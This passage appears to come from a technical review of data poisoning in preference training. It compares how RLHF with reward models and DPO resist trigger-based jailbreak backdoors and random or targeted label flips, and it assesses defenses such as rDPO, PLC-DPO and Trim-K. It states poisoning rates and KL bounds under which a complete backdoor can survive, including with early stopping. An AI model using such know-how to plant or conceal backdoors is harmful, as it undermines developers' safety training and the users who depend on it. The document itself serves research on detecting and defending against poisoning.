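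To compare the two methods directly, researchers would train each on versions of the same dataset in which the poisoned comparisons were chosen at random, by DPO's implicit reward, or by a clean reward model's scores. Poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% would cover the gap in the existing DPO results. The researchers would measure every model's share of harmful answers and clean-reward gap on the same prompts, and repeat the training runs to see how much the thresholds vary.

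If Pathmanathan and colleagues are right, reward-model RLHF and DPO will have similar thresholds for random poison, and their thresholds will differ only for selected poison. If Sanderson and colleagues' result holds up, DPO will have the lower threshold for both kinds.

One additional run could show whether a difference comes from the reward model or from PPO. A researcher could relabel all the training comparisons, including the triggered ones, with the poisoned reward model and then train a policy on the new labels with DPO. If this produced a backdoor at a poisoning rate where PPO did not, the poison must have remained in the reward model's labels, and the resistance would come from PPO. If the backdoor disappeared, the reward model had probably filtered the poison out.

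## Evidence from random label errors and imperfect reward models

Researchers have trained reward models and DPO policies on comparisons with the same share of randomly flipped labels, and neither method was consistently more robust. These results are a poor guide to backdoors because random errors weaken a preference without reversing it, while an attacker can reverse it completely on a small set of prompts.

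### Weaker preferences, not reversed ones

Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and that random errors then flip each label with probability ε. The share of labels favoring A becomes

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

Random errors at rate ε multiply the share's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε, so the majority still favors the same response as long as ε is below 50%. If 90% of honest labels favor A over B, an error rate of 20% leaves 74% in favor and an error rate of 40% leaves 58%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's lead in reward falls from 2.2 points to 1.05 at the 20% error rate and 0.32 at the 40% rate. At β = 0.1, even a lead of 0.32 makes the optimal policy multiply A's odds against B by about 25.

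With enough data, then, both methods should still learn the right preferences, but the amount needed grows quickly with the error rate. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) showed in *Provably Robust DPO* that a version of DPO corrected for random errors needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons to keep the same guarantee, where ε is the error rate. That is 2.8 times as many at an error rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

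The formula also describes a trigger attack if ε can differ between prompts. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons produces an average error rate of 0.5%, but the rate is close to 100% on prompts with the trigger and zero on the others. In the formula, a rate above 50% reverses the preference. Random errors at the same average rate would flip only about one of the 212 triggered comparisons.

### The same errors in both methods

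Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. These flips added to any errors already in the data. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B for three epochs and used GPT-5 to judge how often the trained models' answers beat those of the fine-tuned starting model.

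In the evaluation, each reward model picked the best of 20 answers written by the starting model, so most of the reward-model results involve no further policy training. The results for Qwen on the Anthropic data also include a policy trained with GRPO on the reward model's scores. The table gives the win rates.

| Model and data | Method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
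| Llama, Anthropic | DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama, Anthropic | Reward model, best of 20 | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama, TL;DR | DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Llama, TL;DR | Reward model, best of 20 | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen, Anthropic | DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen, Anthropic | Reward model, best of 20 | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen, Anthropic | Reward model, GRPO | 55.0% | 54.0% | 48.5% |
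| Qwen, TL;DR | DPO | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen, TL;DR | Reward model, best of 20 | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowered DPO's results by 5 to 9 points and those of best-of-20 selection by 2 to 8. DPO lost more in three of the four settings, at both 20% and 40%. This slightly favors the reward model, but best-of-20 selection only picks among the starting model's answers, which is a much milder intervention than three epochs of DPO.

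The GRPO runs allow a fairer comparison, but which method looks more robust depends on whether we measure the drop in win rate or the final win rate. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%, GRPO's win rate fell by 6.5 points and DPO's by 17.2. But GRPO had gained little even with no flips, and at 40% its policy was no better than the starting model, while DPO's still won 58.2% of the time. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so GRPO's one-point drop at 20% could be due to chance.

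The GRPO runs also sampled only two answers per prompt. If the researchers kept GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, the two answers received advantages of opposite sign and the same fixed size, however small the gap between their rewards. Random errors that narrowed the gap would then do no harm unless they changed which answer had the higher reward.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues compared DPO with PPO itself, on an easier task. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They used 10,000 comparisons and flipped 40% of the labels. Both methods reached an average reward of 0.99 without flips, but DPO fell to 0.88 and PPO to 0.78 with them. The spread of the scores suggests that nearly all were close to 0 or 1, which would mean that roughly 12% of DPO's reviews and 22% of PPO's were negative.

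PPO did worse here, but the evidence is weak because the average reward in the DPO run varied during training by more than the difference between the methods. It was 0.93 after 200 training steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 from step 600 onward.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, used the same task to examine how random flips affect DPO. With 10% or 30% of the labels flipped, the policy moved away from the reference model more slowly during one epoch, as expected if the errors shrink the leads. With 40% flipped, lowering β did not bring performance back to that of a model trained on clean data. A lower β should largely make up for smaller leads, so the network was probably also memorizing individual false labels.

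### Does tolerance of disagreement explain tolerance of poisoning?

These results count against Rando and Tramèr's suggestion that RLHF resists poisoning because it copes with disagreement between annotators. On the Anthropic data, Llama's reward model was nearly as useful after 20% of its labels were flipped at random, but flipping only 0.5% of labels, in comparisons that contained a trigger, was enough to mislead Rando and Tramèr's reward models. The tasks differ, but the rate that misled their models was 40 times lower than the rate Llama's tolerated.

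DPO also tolerates a good deal of random label error, but it still learned a backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments when 1.5% of the data was poisoned. Tolerance of random error therefore can't explain why PPO resisted the same attack.

Annotators are more likely to make mistakes when two answers are similar. Wang, Liu and colleagues simulated this with Qwen by flipping the labels of close pairs more often, while keeping the average error rate at 20% or 40%. DPO's win rates were 68.7% and 56.4%, almost the same as with uniform flips. Concentrating errors on close pairs therefore seems to make little difference, as long as the errors don't consistently favor one kind of answer.

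These results also suggest that an attacker who flips labels at random, without a trigger, would have to falsify a large part of the data to do serious damage.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If developers know the error rate, they can correct for it. The method that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues call rDPO subtracts part of the loss that the opposite label would have produced. For a label favoring A over B, it minimizes

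[(1 − ε) · L(A over B) − ε · L(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε)

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. Suppose that the honest label favors A. The dataset then contains that label with probability 1 − ε and the opposite one with probability ε. Averaged over both cases, the terms with L(B over A) cancel and the clean loss L(A over B) remains.

The same correction works for a reward model if L is the reward model's loss. PPO then trains on the corrected scores as usual. On the movie-review task with 40% of labels flipped, the correction raised the average reward from 0.88 to 0.99 for DPO and from 0.78 to 0.94 for PPO.

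The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight of every comparison in the gradient, which is 2 when the error rate ε is 40%. Once the model scores the better answer three points higher, a false label ordinarily has a weight of 0.95 and an honest one 0.05, so the false label has about 20 times as much influence. The correction raises these weights to 2.95 and 2.05, which reduces the ratio to 1.4. Training then works more like a majority vote, which gives the right result if most labels are honest.

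This requires errors to be independent of one another and equally likely on every comparison, at a rate below 50%. The developer also has to know the rate. In practice, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried several values on Anthropic's data and found that 10% worked best.

No single value of ε works against a trigger attack. Setting ε to the overall poisoning rate of 0.5% adds only about 0.005 to each weight, which changes almost nothing. Setting it near 100% to match the triggered prompts makes the correction reverse the honest labels on all other prompts.

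Wang, Liu and colleagues use a different correction, which applies the noise formula to the model's own prediction. If m is A's lead in reward or implicit reward, the loss for a label favoring A is

− log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]

With the correct ε, this loss has its minimum in the right place, which is enough for training. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had rejected it as biased because its average value differs from the clean loss's. At 40% flips on the Anthropic data, Llama reached a win rate of 85.6% with this loss, compared with 84.4% for rDPO and 69.8% for plain DPO. The reward-model version raised Qwen's win rate after GRPO from 48.5% to 56.5%. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best of several settings for each corrected method at each error rate, while plain DPO had no setting to tune.

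Their theory treats every honest preference as certain. If people are split 60 to 40, the data look the same as a unanimous preference with 40% of the labels flipped, and a loss designed for a 40% error rate will keep increasing the margin of the majority's preferred response over the other.

In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) also object to using one error rate for all comparisons. Their method compares the model's current gap in implicit reward between the two answers with a running average, then keeps the label, reverses it, or treats the answers as tied. In tests across several models and datasets, its models beat plain DPO 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

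A trigger could defeat this approach as well. PLC-DPO starts with a period of ordinary DPO because the model's judgments are unreliable at first. If the model learns during this period that the trigger reverses preferences, its leads will agree with the false labels, and the method will keep those labels.

### A defense against chosen flips

Yang and colleagues designed Trim-K Robust-DPO to defend against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. In log-linear DPO, a flip shifts the gradient by βΔψ. The length of this shift doesn't depend on which answer the label favors, so an attacker who only flips labels can't hide which comparisons could shift the gradient most. The developer assumes at most K flips and removes the K comparisons with the longest possible shifts before training.

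The method removes comparisons without trying to identify false labels, so it also removes correctly labeled ones, including many that the model could have learned from. But it limits the damage from any flipped labels that remain. A softer version gives these comparisons less weight instead of removing them.

Yang and colleagues tested the defense on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, using a log-linear policy on top of a frozen text encoder. They flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, by choosing the flips that shift the gradient most, and by choosing flips that steer training toward a target policy. The table gives the KL divergence between the policy trained on clean data and each policy trained on flipped data. Lower values mean the attack changed the policy less.

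| Training method | Random flips | Flips with the largest shifts | Flips toward a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with ridge penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with ridge penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Although every column has the same number of false labels, targeted flips moved undefended DPO seven times as far as random flips did. This is probably the clearest evidence that the effects of random errors poorly predict the effects of targeted ones, even without a trigger.

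rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. At an assumed error rate of 30%, its correction makes each flip shift the gradient 2.5 times as far as in plain DPO. That does no lasting harm when the flips point in many directions and the correction cancels them on average, but it magnifies the damage when an attacker has lined them up.

Trim-K worked well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons it removes. In the targeted attack, only 42% of the flipped comparisons were ones that Trim-K removes, and Trim-K alone did slightly worse than no defense. The ridge penalty gave most of the protection against this attack, and trimming added a little.

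The 30% rate is far above the poisoning rates in most attacks on language models. In a smaller test with targeted flips of 5% of labels, all the defenses with a ridge penalty left the policy further from the clean one than undefended DPO did. On Anthropic's data, the divergence was 0.039 with the penalty and 0.015 without any defense. Trim-K's guarantee covers only flipped labels, so it doesn't extend to an attacker who alters prompts to insert a trigger.

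### Optimizing against an imperfect score

There is also an indirect reason to expect a reward model to amplify the effect of poisoned comparisons. Training a policy to get high scores favors answers that the reward model overrates as well as good ones, so harder optimization can turn small errors in the scores into large changes in behavior.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimized policies against the smaller ones. The true reward, as scored by the large model, first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

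true reward = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline smaller.

DPO also overoptimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found that the quality of models trained with DPO and two similar methods peaked and then declined as the policy moved away from the reference model, often before the end of the first epoch. Overoptimization is therefore a reason to expect either method to amplify errors, but it does not suggest that a separate reward model is more dangerous.

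The 2026 results with flipped labels include a possible case of such damage. With 40% of the labels in the Anthropic data flipped, the answers that Qwen's reward model picked as the best of 20 beat the starting model's default answer only 43.9% of the time. Selection by this reward model seems to have made the answers worse, but the study doesn't report how often a randomly picked answer would have won, which could also be less than half the time. When a reward model was trained on the same flipped labels with the corrected loss, its picks won 58.2% of the time.

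Optimizing an imperfect score can still improve answers. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 20 answers will then be about 1.3 points above average in true quality, compared with about 1.9 if the score were perfect.

Large errors on rare answers are more dangerous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that if extreme errors are common enough, a policy can get a very high reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true quality. Loosening the KL penalty still improves quality when errors are rarely extreme. The reward models they tested seemed to have these milder errors.

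### Ordinary error and planted error

Mild errors in ordinary reward models are weak evidence about poisoned ones, because an attacker can create large errors on purpose. An attacker also needs the policy to exploit a particular error, whereas in ordinary overoptimization the policy exploits whichever of the many errors are easiest to reach.

Overoptimization is therefore a better guide to attacks that reward something the policy already does, such as writing long answers, than to jailbreak backdoors, which depend on answers the policy may almost never write.

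A backdoor also requires much less movement away from the reference model. Suppose one kind of harmful answer has a probability of 0.1% and the backdoor makes it certain whenever the trigger is present. The KL divergence on a triggered prompt must then be at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If 5% of prompts contain the trigger and nothing else changes, the average divergence can be as low as about 0.35. DPO policies in Wu, Xie and colleagues' movie-review experiments exceeded a divergence of 10. A developer who stops training early enough to avoid ordinary overoptimization could still end up with a complete backdoor.
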